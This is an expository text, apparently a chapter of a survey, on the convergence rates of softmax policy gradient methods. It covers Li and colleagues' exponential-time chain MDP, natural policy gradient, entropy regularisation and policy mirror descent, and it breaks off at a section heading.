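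Mei and colleagues also compared softmax and escort policies in experiments with neural networks. In a maze of four rooms with one goal worth 1 and four worth 0.7, softmax policies trained with exact gradients often got stuck because of the lesser goals, while escort policies with $p = 2$ quickly found the best one. They also trained networks to label handwritten digits, using the probability of the correct label as the reward and small random batches of images. Softmax training reached plateaus even when the starting policy was nearly uniform, but escort training with $p = 4$ did not. A uniform start therefore protects a network less than one would expect from the bandit theorem.

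### What researchers believed at the end of 2020

Softmax policy gradient was now known to need a number of updates proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with exact gradients and full coverage, without any penalty term. The known bandit examples of extreme slowness all began with a policy that gave the best arm too little probability, and given the bandit theorem, starting from the uniform policy seemed an easy precaution. Mei and colleagues recommended this for exact gradients, but warned that it isn't sufficient when the gradients are noisy.

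The abstract of the paper on convergence rates says that the constant depends on the problem and the initialization, and the conclusion mentions an "unpleasant dependence on the initial parameter values". The paper also says that this dependence is difficult to describe in general, even for bandits. The escort paper adds that the worst-case dependence of the softmax bound on the numbers of states and actions can be exponential. This agreed with Agarwal and colleagues' conjecture, but nobody had yet constructed an MDP in which softmax policy gradient provably takes that long from a uniform start.

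## 2021: a proof that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time

In February 2021, Li and colleagues constructed an MDP in which softmax policy gradient takes more than exponentially many updates, even when it starts from a uniform policy. Their proof follows the algorithm through a chain of states. At each state, the updates first make the best action less likely, and the later they begin to favor it, the longer the policy takes to recover.

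### The theorem

The theorem assumes the following:

- The algorithm has exact gradients and uses a constant step size $\eta$ below $(1-\gamma)^2/5$.
- The starting policy gives all actions in a state the same probability.
- Training episodes start in a uniformly random state.
- The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0.96, so the effective horizon is longer than 25 steps.
- The number of states is at least $c_3(1-\gamma)^{-6}$.

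Under these conditions there is an MDP, with at most three actions per state, on which the algorithm needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

updates before the gap $V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\theta}(s)$, averaged over all states, falls to 0.07. The numbers $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are positive constants that don't depend on $\gamma$, $\eta$ or the number of states.

These assumptions rule out the explanations for slow training that earlier work had identified. There is no sampling noise, training can start in every state, and the initial policy is uniform, which prevents slow training in bandits. The step-size limit also allows larger steps than the convergence theorems of Agarwal and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues, which use steps of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$.

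An error of 0.07 is also a modest target. The best value in each state of the chain is between about 0.7 and 1, so the theorem describes a plateau far from the optimum, not slow progress in the last few decimal places. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, 2026) gives a version for the error in the worst state instead of the average error, with a threshold of 0.15.

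### Reading the double exponent

Write $E$ for the exponent $2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}$, so that the bound is $c_1/\eta$ times $|\mathcal S|^E$. For a fixed discount factor, $E$ is a fixed number and the bound is a polynomial in the number of states. But $E$ doubles whenever the effective horizon grows by $1/c_2$, and doubling $E$ squares $|\mathcal S|^E$. With a million states, the growth looks like this:

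| $c_2/(1-\gamma)$ | $E$ | $\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^E$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10^6$ |
| 1 | 2 | $10^{12}$ |
| 2 | 4 | $10^{24}$ |
| 3 | 8 | $10^{48}$ |
| 4 | 16 | $10^{96}$ |

Each row doubles the number of zeros in the number of updates, whereas ordinary exponential growth would multiply the number of updates by the same factor each time. At a million updates per second, $10^{12}$ updates take 12 days and $10^{24}$ take about 30 billion years.

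### The chain

The hard MDP is a chain of positions numbered from $H$ down to 1. An agent that acts well moves towards position 1 or 2, where it collects a reward close to 1. At every earlier position it can instead stop, take a reward of about 0.5, and enter a final state where nothing more happens.

Three kinds of states make up the chain:

- Buffer states are at positions 1 and 2. The right action gives a reward of $\gamma^2$ at position 1 and $\gamma^4$ at position 2, and the wrong action gives the same amount with a minus sign.
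- Primary states are at positions 3 to $H$ and have three actions, which can be called stop, gamble and continue.
- Adjoint states sit between them. The adjoint state $\bar s$ offers a choice between stopping and moving on to position $s$.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint $\bar s$ | Stop | $\gamma\tau_s$ | End |
| Adjoint $\bar s$ | Continue | 0 | Position $s$ |
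| Primary $s$ | Stop | $r_s+\gamma^2p\,\tau_{s-2}$ | End |
| Primary $s$ | Gamble | $r_s$ | Adjoint state of $s-2$ with probability $p$, otherwise the end |
| Primary $s$ | Continue | 0 | Adjoint state of $s-1$ |

Here $\tau_s = 0.5\,\gamma^{2s/3}$ and $r_s = 0.5\,\gamma^{2s/3+5/6}$, both slightly below 0.5, and $p$ is a small probability proportional to $1-\gamma$. The best policy always continues, so position $s$ has value $\gamma^{2s}$.

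Continuing is the best action only if the agent will act well afterwards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and, for illustration, $p=(1-\gamma)/6$, the three actions at position 5 have these values:

| Action at position 5 | Before the policy has learned positions 3 and 4 | After it has learned 3 | After it has learned 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Gamble | 0.480 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
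| Continue | 0.477 | 0.477 | 0.904 |

(Before the policy has learned a position, the table assumes that it stops in the adjoint state leading there.)

In the first column, continuing means waiting one step for a reward of 0.482 instead of taking 0.480 now, and discounting makes that slightly worse than stopping. The gradient therefore lowers the logit for continuing, which is the right direction given what the policy currently does at positions 3 and 4. Although the disadvantage is only 0.003, if it persists for long, the policy may almost never continue by the time continuing is worth 0.904.

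### Crossing times

To track this, Li and colleagues define each position's crossing time $t_s$ as the first update at which its value reaches the threshold $\tau_s$. At position 5 in the example, the threshold is 0.484, while stopping gives 0.480 and gambling gives at most 0.481. The value can therefore reach the threshold only if the policy continues often enough, and only after continuing has become worthwhile.

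The central step of the proof is a recursion between crossing times. Up to a constant factor, and with time measured as the number of updates multiplied by the step size,

$$t_s \;\gtrsim\; (t_{s-2})^{1.5}.$$

A rough calculation shows where the 1.5 comes from. Let $T$ be the crossing time of position $s-2$, and ignore constant factors.

1. Before $T$, stopping and gambling at position $s$ are almost equally good, so both stay common. Continuing is slightly worse. Its logit falls at a rate proportional to its own probability, so the fall slows down as continuing becomes rarer, and its probability after time $T$ is about $1/T$.
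2. After the policy has learned position $s-2$, gambling is better than stopping, and the probability of stopping also falls to about $1/T$. The gradients in a state add up to zero, so the logit for stopping falls by about $\frac12\log T$ while the logit for gambling rises by about as much. The logit for continuing barely moves. Its probability relative to gambling therefore shrinks by another factor of $\sqrt T$, to about $T^{-1.5}$.
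3. Once the policy has learned position $s-1$ and the adjoint state leading there, continuing is by far the best action. But its gradient is its advantage multiplied by a probability of $T^{-1.5}$, so raising that probability to an appreciable level takes about $T^{1.5}$.

The second stage lasts long enough because, by time $T$, the probability of continuing from the adjoint state before $s-1$ has also fallen to about $1/T$ and takes roughly another $T$ to recover.

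The gamble makes recovery much slower than in a simple chain of stop-or-continue choices. With just those two actions, the probability of continuing would fall only to $1/T$, and recovery would take time proportional to $T$. Adding the gamble makes the recovery time grow as a power of $T$ with an exponent greater than 1.

Repeated powers grow very quickly. Starting from a time of $10^3$, four applications of the recursion alone give about $3\times10^4$, $6\times10^6$, $10^{10}$ and $1.5\times10^{15}$. At a million updates per second, with one update per unit of time, the starting time is a millisecond and the last is 49 years. A fifth application gives almost two billion years.

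### What the number of states and the horizon contribute

The number of states determines the first delay. With uniform starts, only one episode in $|\mathcal S|$ begins in any given buffer state, so the policy needs on the order of $|\mathcal S|/\eta$ updates to learn what to do there. This delay is harmful because the policy changes faster in the rest of the chain. Each primary and adjoint state has a group of booster states, which lead to it, and each group is a fixed share of all states, proportional to $1-\gamma$. Training therefore visits the chain far more often than any single buffer state. While the policy is still learning what to do at the end of the chain, the other positions receive many effective updates, all of which make continuing rarer.

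The booster states are also why a short chain can keep the average error above 0.07. The chain has so few states that it hardly affects an average over all states, but each booster state has the same low value as the position it leads to.

The horizon determines how often the recursion applies. The chain can't be arbitrarily long, because the value $\gamma^{2s}$ of continuing has to stay well above the 0.5 available for stopping. The constants in Li and colleagues' proof require $H$ to be below $0.19/(1-\gamma)$, which gives the following upper limits:

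| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Longest chain | Applications of the recursion | Power of the first delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 189 | 94 | $4\times10^{16}$ |

The last column is 1.5 raised to the number of applications. Rewriting it as a power of 2 gives the form in the theorem, with $c_2$ at most about 0.056. So in this proof, the exponent doubles each time the effective horizon grows by a fixed amount of 18 or more steps. Near $\gamma=0.96$ the chain is too short for the growth to be meaningfully exponential, while at 0.999 the bound is too large to compare with any physical quantity.

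### Why a 1/t rate can still hold

Softmax policy gradient converges at a 1/t rate on this MDP too. The probability of continuing never reaches zero, so every position eventually recovers and the optimal-action constant $c$ is positive, though extremely small.

The two theorems together show how small. With uniform starts, the 2020 bound on the error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{|\mathcal S|^4}{c^2(1-\gamma)^6\,t}.$$

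If the error is still above 0.07 after $L$ updates, the bound must also be above 0.07 at $t=L$, so $c$ is at most a constant times $|\mathcal S|^2/\big((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt L\big)$. For instance, if $L$ is $|\mathcal S|^{20}$, $c$ is at most of order $|\mathcal S|^{-8}(1-\gamma)^{-3}$.

The known bounds for plain softmax policy gradient with exact gradients now compare as follows:

| Source | Kind of bound | Updates to reach error $\varepsilon$ |
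|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Upper, every MDP | Finite, no formula |
| Mei and colleagues | Upper, every MDP | Proportional to $1/(c^2\varepsilon)$, with further polynomial factors |
| Mei and colleagues | Lower, every MDP with a unique best action in each state | $(1-\gamma)^5(\Delta^*)^2/(12\varepsilon)$, for small enough $\varepsilon$ |
| Li and colleagues | Lower, one family of MDPs | $\frac{c_1}{\eta}\lvert\mathcal S\rvert^{2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$, for $\varepsilon = 0.07$ |

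Unlike the 2020 lower bound, the 2021 one explains long plateaus, but only on MDPs built for the proof. In a talk about the theorem, Li and colleagues warned that "asymptotic convergence" might mean "taking forever".

### Why good coverage does not help

Starting training more evenly across the states would fix the tiny gradients in the 2019 chain. But in Li and colleagues' MDP the starts are already uniform, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is at most the number of states. That limit is large for a large MDP, but the known upper bounds depend on the coefficient only through its square.

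Coverage controls only one factor in the softmax gradient, the frequency of visits to each state. Here the probability of the right action becomes tiny, and the mismatch coefficient doesn't measure that. The booster states increase visits to the chain, but early in training this only makes the policy abandon the right action faster.

Other methods solve the same MDP in polynomial time under the same assumptions. For projected gradient ascent, which updates the table of probabilities directly, the 2019 bound grows at most like $|\mathcal S|^3$. For softmax with a log barrier, it grows at most like $|\mathcal S|^4$, because the penalty keeps the probability of continuing from collapsing. The bound for the natural policy gradient doesn't depend on the number of states. So the difficulty comes from combining plain gradient steps with the softmax formula, not from local search in general.

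*Structure Matters* (Klein, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that value iteration solves this problem in at most $|\mathcal S|$ sweeps, because it works backwards from the end of the chain and never evaluates an action by what an untrained policy would do next.

They use the same idea in a policy gradient method called DynPG. It first trains a policy for a one-step problem. It then freezes that policy, adds a step at the beginning, and trains a new policy for the added step only, with the frozen one choosing the later actions. Each round adds another step. On the hard chain, it matters that the later actions stay fixed while the new policy trains, and that each new policy starts from equal probabilities. If a policy learned to stop at position 5 in an early round, the next round doesn't have to undo that.

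With exact gradients and uniform training starts, Klein and colleagues prove that DynPG comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in every state after a total of at most

$$\frac{48R^*|\mathcal A|^2|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon}\left\lceil\frac{\log\big(6R^*/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

gradient steps, where $R^*$ is the largest possible size of a reward. For three actions, rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.15$, this is about $4\times10^{12}$ times the number of states. It's still a very large number, but it has no hidden constant, and it grows in proportion to the number of states instead of a high power of it. The price is memory, because the method stores one policy per round. Klein and colleagues suggest a variant that stores only the latest policy and a learned estimate of $Q$, but they have no convergence guarantee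 for it.

### How large the hard problems are

The theorem holds only for MDPs with at least $c_3(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ states. This minimum is about $2.4\times10^8\,c_3$ at $\gamma=0.96$ and $10^{12}\,c_3$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

Li and colleagues don't give a value for $c_3$, but their proof implies that it is above about $6\times10^{37}$. The theorem as proved therefore requires more than $10^{46}$ states at $\gamma=0.96$ and about $6\times10^{49}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, roughly half the number of atoms in the Earth. No computer could store a table with one row per state for an MDP that large, let alone compute exact gradients for it.

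The requirement is so large because of the constant factor in the recursion. If each crossing time is at least $k$ times the 1.5th power of an earlier one, the times are guaranteed to grow only once they exceed $1/k^2$. With a factor of $10^{-3}$, the first delay must exceed a million. Small factors accumulate at each stage of the proof, and the first delay, which is proportional to the number of states, has to be large enough to outweigh them.

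A more careful proof could probably use far smaller MDPs. Li and colleagues wanted the form of the dependence and had no reason to optimize the constants. The mechanism is also visible in small problems. In the two-state example with a reward of 0.6 for stopping, the probability of the optimal action dips before it rises, though only from 0.50 to 0.49. The theorem doesn't determine the number of states, between two and $10^{46}$, at which the delays become serious.

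The proof also covers only one algorithm, softmax policy gradient with a constant step size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive step sizes might be faster. They also leave open how regularization other than the log barrier, in particular an entropy bonus, affects convergence time.

### Whether a worst case matters

An algorithm with an exponential lower bound can still be useful in practice. For example, Howard's policy iteration, the version that updates every state at once, usually finishes after a few rounds. Yet *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the number of iterations it needs can grow exponentially with the number of states, even when all transitions are deterministic, no state has more than four actions, and the goal is the best long-run average reward.

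Smoothed analysis tests whether hard problems are isolated cases by making small random changes to a problem and measuring how long the algorithm then takes on average. If that average is polynomial, hard cases are so isolated that real data will rarely match one. *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applied this to policy iteration and showed that Howard's method still needs at least subexponentially many iterations (fewer than exponential, but more than any polynomial) after small changes to the hard problems. So hard cases for an algorithm that is fast in practice aren't necessarily isolated.

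Li and colleagues' MDP looks more fragile than that. The 1.5 in the recursion depends on a near-tie between stopping and gambling in the first stage, which the rewards are chosen to produce. If a small random change made one of them better by a fixed amount from the start, the first stage would leave two rare actions instead of one, and the same rough calculation would give a final probability of about $1/T$ for continuing, not $T^{-1.5}$. Each delay would then be a multiple of an earlier one instead of a power of it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that such changes would remove the double exponent, though the delays might still grow exponentially along the chain.

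Li and colleagues' case for the result doesn't depend on such MDPs being common. The lower bound shows that softmax policy gradient is slower than natural policy gradient in the worst case, and that its weaker upper bound wasn't only due to a looser analysis. They conclude that faster convergence is likely to require a different update rule or some form of regularization. The theorem also rules out any bound for plain softmax policy gradient that is polynomial in the number of states and the effective horizon and holds for all MDPs. To prove a polynomial bound, later researchers need an extra assumption about the MDP that excludes this chain.

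### What is known about more typical problems

There is little evidence about ordinary MDPs. Klein and colleagues expect plain policy gradient to do well in simpler environments, where their more complex method would have no advantage. Their one numerical comparison used an MDP chosen because its noisy rewards mislead plain policy gradient. Plain policy gradient came within 0.01 of the best value in about 80 percent of 2,000 runs. Those runs used sampled gradients, so the failures have a different cause from the delays in Li and colleagues' chain.

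*On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2024) bounds the error of policy gradient using a measure of the MDP's complexity that, in some problems, doesn't grow with the number of states or actions. The analysis also covers discounted rewards. Such bounds show that a large state space doesn't have to make learning slow, but they don't establish how often softmax policy gradient is used on problems with a tiny $c$.

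The construction indicates that a long delay requires three conditions. The best action in a state must depend on skills that the policy learns later, some alternative must give slightly more reward until it learns them, and the policy must update the early decision much faster than it learns those skills. A long task can meet all three conditions if finishing early gives more reward at first. If the policy learns the later skills quickly, as in the two-state example, the probability of the best action falls only slightly and the delay is short.

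## Changed update rules that reduce the dependence on state-space size

The softmax gradient multiplies each action's advantage by how often the policy visits the state and how likely it is to take the action. Learning is slow on Li and colleagues' chain because the probabilities of the actions that matter become tiny. The natural policy gradient (NPG) divides out both factors, and its iteration bound contains neither the number of states nor the mismatch coefficient.

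### The natural policy gradient as a multiplicative update

Plain gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. This is a poor measure of how much the policy changes, because moving a logit by 1 matters a lot for an action with probability 0.5 and hardly at all for one with probability $10^{-6}$. NPG measures steps by the change in the action probabilities instead. It does this with the Fisher information matrix,

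$$F = \mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi}_\rho}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)^\top\big],$$

and the update $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta F^{\dagger}\nabla V$, where $F^\dagger$ is a pseudoinverse (an inverse that ignores directions in which $F$ is zero).

For a tabular softmax policy, $F$ has one block per state, equal to $d^\pi_\rho(s)$ times $\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. Multiplying this block by the state's vector of advantages gives

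$$d^\pi_\rho(s)\,\pi(a|s)\Big(A^\pi(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b|s)A^\pi(s,b)\Big) = d^\pi_\rho(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,A^\pi(s,a),$$

because the average advantage in a state is zero. The right-hand side is $1-\gamma$ times the softmax gradient. Applying $F^\dagger$ to the gradient therefore gives back the advantages divided by $1-\gamma$, up to a constant per state that doesn't affect the policy. The update is

$$\theta_{t+1}(s,a)=\theta_t(s,a)+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}A^{\pi_t}(s,a), \qquad \pi_{t+1}(a|s)=\pi_t(a|s)\,\frac{e^{\eta A^{\pi_t}(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}}{Z_t(s)},$$

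where $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In a bandit, this amounts to multiplying each arm's probability by $e^{\eta r(a)}$ and renormalising. Take the three arms with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the bad starting probabilities 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. With $\eta=0.4$, the ratio of the best arm's probability to the second arm's grows by 4 percent per update, however small both are. The best arm reaches probability 0.99 after 156 updates, whereas plain softmax with the same step size needs more than 7,000 just to leave the wrong corner. NPG also works with much larger steps, and with $\eta=40$ it reaches 0.99 in two updates.

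In an MDP, a good action's probability can still fall under NPG while the policy acts badly in the states that follow, but it recovers quickly. At position 5 of Li and colleagues' chain, continuing first looks 0.003 worse than stopping and later turns out to be 0.42 better. NPG changes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities in proportion to that difference, so one later update undoes about 130 earlier ones. Under plain softmax, the change is also multiplied by the tiny probability of continuing, so recovery is slow.

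### Why the bound contains no state count

Agarwal and colleagues prove the bound by solving the update for the advantage:

$$A^{\pi_t}(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\,\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\,Z_t(s)}{\pi_t(a|s)}.$$

Substituting this into the performance difference lemma turns the error into a change in distance from the optimal policy, plus a remainder:

$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_t}(\rho)=\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\pi^*}_\rho}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s\|\pi_{t,s})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_s\|\pi_{t+1,s})+\log Z_t(s)\Big].$$

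KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Summing the equation over $T$ updates cancels all the KL terms except the first and last. If the starting policy is uniform, what remains is at most $\log|\mathcal A|$.

A second use of the performance difference lemma, this time between consecutive policies, controls the remainder. For every distribution $\nu$ of starting states,

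$$V^{\pi_{t+1}}(\nu)-V^{\pi_t}(\nu)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{\eta}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu}\log Z_t(s)\;\ge\;0.$$

An NPG update thus never lowers the value of any state. The proof can choose $\nu$ to be $d^{\pi^*}_\rho$, the states the optimal policy visits, even though no training episode starts from that distribution. Projected ascent needed the mismatch coefficient to translate between the optimal policy's states and the training starts, and here there is nothing to translate. The total improvement can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

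$$V^*(\rho)-V^{\pi_T}(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}.$$

If $\eta$ is at least $(1-\gamma)^2\log|\mathcal A|$, the first term is no larger than the second, and $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates are enough. This minimum step size still depends on the number of actions, but it is small. For $\gamma=0.99$ and four actions, it is 0.00014.

For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 20,000 updates whatever the number of states, against $1.8\times10^{20}$ for projected gradient ascent on the 10×10 grid.

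### What an update costs

The work per update still depends on the number of states. Each update needs the exact advantage of every action in every reachable state. For a billion states and four actions, that is four billion numbers, recomputed 20,000 times. Computing them by repeated sweeps over the states takes several hundred sweeps per policy, while value iteration solves the whole grid problem to the same accuracy in under 1,000 sweeps in total. So NPG's bound is good for a policy gradient method, but it isn't a reason to use NPG when the MDP is known.

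When the program has to estimate these values from samples, the state count returns explicitly. Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini (2023), in *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent*, analyse a family of methods that includes NPG, given a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. They need on the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^2}$$

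samples, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, and some achieve it. On the grid, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two formulas give $4\times10^{18}$ and $4\times10^8$ samples. The factor $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ is unavoidable, because the simulator has to try every action in every state at least once. The other five powers of the horizon may come from the method or from the analysis.

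Sampling also makes NPG's indifference to small probabilities a liability, since a few lucky rewards can lock the policy onto a bad action.

### Entropy regularisation: faster convergence to a different policy

A bonus for randomness makes NPG converge at a linear rate. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, add $\tau$ times the policy's discounted entropy to the objective. The NPG update becomes

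$$\log\pi_{t+1}(a|s)=(1-\alpha)\log\pi_t(a|s)+\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\,Q_\tau^{\pi_t}(s,a)-b_t(s),$$

where $\alpha=\eta\tau/(1-\gamma)$, $Q_\tau$ includes future entropy bonuses, and $b_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Each update keeps only a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the old log-probabilities. The effect of early mistakes therefore fades geometrically, so later updates don't have to reverse it in full.

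For any step size up to $(1-\gamma)/\tau$, the theorem is

$$\|Q_\tau^*-Q_\tau^{\pi_{t+1}}\|_\infty\;\le\;C_1\,\gamma\,(1-\eta\tau)^t,$$

where $C_1$ is an explicit combination of the initial errors in $Q_\tau$ and in the log-probabilities. The required number of updates depends on $C_1$ only through its logarithm. At the largest allowed step size the old policy drops out of the formula entirely, and the error shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per update. If the program only has estimates of $Q_\tau$, the error shrinks at the same rate down to a floor proportional to the estimation error.

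The limit is the best policy for the modified objective, though. In a bandit, that policy is the softmax of $r/\tau$. For the arms with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1, $\tau=1$ gives the best arm a probability of only 0.43, and the mean reward is 0.20 below that arm's reward. With $\tau=0.1$, the probability is 0.73 and the gap is 0.027.

In an MDP the loss is at most $\tau\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, so a small target error requires a small $\tau$. Cen and colleagues recommend $\tau=(1-\gamma)\varepsilon/(4\log|\mathcal A|)$, which is about 0.0018 for the grid with $\varepsilon=1$. Their theorem then guarantees an error of 1 in the original problem after about 640 updates at the largest step size. With a fixed step size, the number of updates is proportional to $1/(\eta\tau)$, which is again roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ because $\tau$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The linear rate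 for the original problem therefore depends on taking larger steps as $\tau$ shrinks.

### Plain gradient ascent with the same bonus

An entropy bonus helps plain softmax gradient ascent much less. Mei and colleagues prove a linear rate for this method too, but the exponent contains the square of the lowest probability the policy gives to any action in any state during training. This constant is even smaller than $c$, which involves only the probabilities of optimal actions. Cen and colleagues point out that the theory does not rule out an exponential dependence on problem size.

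The constant has to be small because it can't exceed the lowest action probability in the policy that training converges to, and that probability falls exponentially as $\tau$ shrinks. In the three-arm bandit with $\tau=0.1$, the worst arm ends up with probability $9\times10^{-5}$. The bandit version of the bound then takes at least 5,500 updates to fall by a factor of $e$, even at the largest step size it allows. Reducing $\tau$ to 0.05 lowers the loss from the bonus from 0.027 to 0.012, but raises the minimum number of updates to 37 million. These update counts come from the bound, and actual training may be much faster.

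Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bias by training in two stages. The best arm has the highest probability in the regularised optimum for any $\tau$, so a program can train with the bonus until that arm is the most probable, then switch the bonus off. After the switch, the constant $c$ is at least $1/K$ for $K$ arms, whatever the starting policy was. The first stage takes on the order of $e^{1/\tau}\log((\tau+1)/\Delta)$ updates, and since $\Delta$ is unknown, the user has to guess when to switch. Mei and colleagues prove these results only for bandits.

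In May 2026, Chen and colleagues proved a linear rate for continuous states and actions, also with plain gradients. Their policies are softmax functions of a weighted sum of features, and their proof relies on an inequality that weakens when the Fisher matrix is nearly singular. To show that the matrix stays away from singularity, they prove that the entropy penalty grows without limit as the weights grow. Training never makes the objective worse, so the weights stay in a bounded region, where the inequality has a positive constant.

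This argument requires the features to represent every $Q_\tau$ exactly, up to a term that depends only on the state. It also fails for some ordinary features, such as piecewise linear "hat" functions on an interval, for which the penalty can level off at $\log 3$ however large the weights become. When the theorem applies, its constant depends on the starting weights, so finding the speed again requires running the algorithm.

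### Mirror descent and policy iteration

NPG belongs to a larger family called policy mirror descent. In every state, the new policy maximises

$$\eta\,\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),\,p\rangle - D_h(p,\pi_t(\cdot|s))$$

over probability distributions $p$. The first term rewards actions with high values, and $D_h$ penalises distance from the old policy. If $D_h$ is the KL divergence, the result is tabular NPG (with $\eta$ in place of $\eta/(1-\gamma)$). Squared Euclidean distance gives a method that adds $\eta Q$ to the probabilities and projects back onto valid distributions.

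As $\eta$ grows, the penalty matters less, and in the limit the policy simply takes the action with the highest $Q$. That is policy iteration, whose largest error over all states shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ per round. How close an update with finite $\eta$ comes follows from the definition. The new policy scores at least as well on the objective as the greedy choice $g$ does, so

$$\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),\,g-\pi_{t+1}(\cdot|s)\rangle\;\le\;\frac{D_h(g,\pi_t(\cdot|s))}{\eta}.$$

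For NPG, $D_h(g,\pi_t)$ is $\log(1/\pi_t(a))$, where $a$ is the greedy action. If that action has probability $10^{-6}$, the logarithm is about 14, and a step size of $\eta=1{,}400$ brings the update within 0.01 of policy iteration. The step size NPG needs therefore grows only with the logarithm of $1/\pi_t(a)$, whereas the softmax gradient for that action shrinks by the full factor of a million.

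Lan and Xiao each proved a 1/t rate for the general family with a constant step size. Lan, and later Zhan and colleagues, proved linear rates for versions with a regularised objective. Xiao also proved a linear rate without regularisation by letting the step size grow geometrically. Each update multiplies his error bound by $1-1/\vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ is the mismatch coefficient divided by $1-\gamma$. For the grid with uniform starts, $\vartheta$ is about 9,100, so reducing the bound from 100 to 1 takes about 42,000 updates.

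The step size has to grow only about a hundredfold over those updates, but the rule that achieves this uses $\vartheta$, which Xiao calls hard to estimate in practice. Dividing the step size by $\gamma$ at every update is always enough and doesn't require estimating $\vartheta$, but after 42,000 updates it would have multiplied the step size by about $10^{183}$. Long before that, the algorithm would be practically the same as policy iteration.

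Bhandari and Russo's *On Linear Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for Finite MDPs* (2020) makes the connection to policy iteration explicit. If the step size is chosen optimally at each update, the update does at least as well as a policy iteration step, because that step is one of the options. This proves linear convergence for NPG, mirror descent and projected ascent. However, the step-size search compares policies by their average value over starting states, while policy iteration's guarantee concerns the worst state. Relating the two introduces a factor of $1/\min_s\rho(s)$, which is at least the number of states.

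Johnson and colleagues removed this last dependence. Their step size depends on the current policy and keeps each update close enough to policy iteration in every state, which gives

$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|_\infty\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k.$$

Their proof avoids the performance difference lemma, so visit frequencies never enter it. They also prove that the step size must adapt in this way to reach the rate $\gamma$, and that no method in the family can have a faster guaranteed rate in its early updates. (A lower bound for all time is impossible, because policy iteration finds an exact optimum after finitely many rounds.)

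Here are the guarantees for the 10×10 grid with $\gamma=0.99$ and an error of 1, all assuming exact values:

| Method | Sufficient updates | What the program must set |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent (Agarwal and colleagues) | $1.8\times10^{20}$ | A fixed step size and training starts in every relevant state |
| NPG (Agarwal and colleagues) | 20,000 | Any fixed step size above 0.00014 |
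| NPG with entropy bonus (Cen and colleagues) | About 640 | A bonus matched to the target error, with the largest step size |
| Mirror descent with adaptive steps (Johnson and colleagues) | 528 | A new step size from the current policy at every update |

The improvement down the table comes mostly from moving closer to policy iteration. With exact values, there is no reason not to use policy iteration itself. Smaller steps are useful because policy iteration can become unstable when the values are estimated, and none of these four numbers measures that instability.

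### Convergence of the policy itself

All these bounds concern the policy's value. If a state has two equally good actions, the value can converge while the policy keeps shifting probability between them. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, rule this out for any constant step size and a broad class of penalties $D_h$. The key step in their proof is to show that the policy converges to a single optimal policy if the errors over all updates have a finite sum.

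With a squared Euclidean penalty, an update can set a probability to exactly zero, and the method then reaches an optimal policy after finitely many updates and stays there. The KL penalty used by NPG never allows this, so NPG only approaches its limit. Its error eventually shrinks by a factor close to $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ per update, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the long-run values of an optimal and a suboptimal action. In the three-arm bandit, $\eta=0.4$ and $\Delta=0.1$ give the 4 percent decrease per update found earlier.

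This linear rate does not require growing step sizes, but it applies only near the end of training. Until then, the guarantee is still the 1/t bound. If the gap is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the final phase is a hundred times slower.

### Training the last decision first

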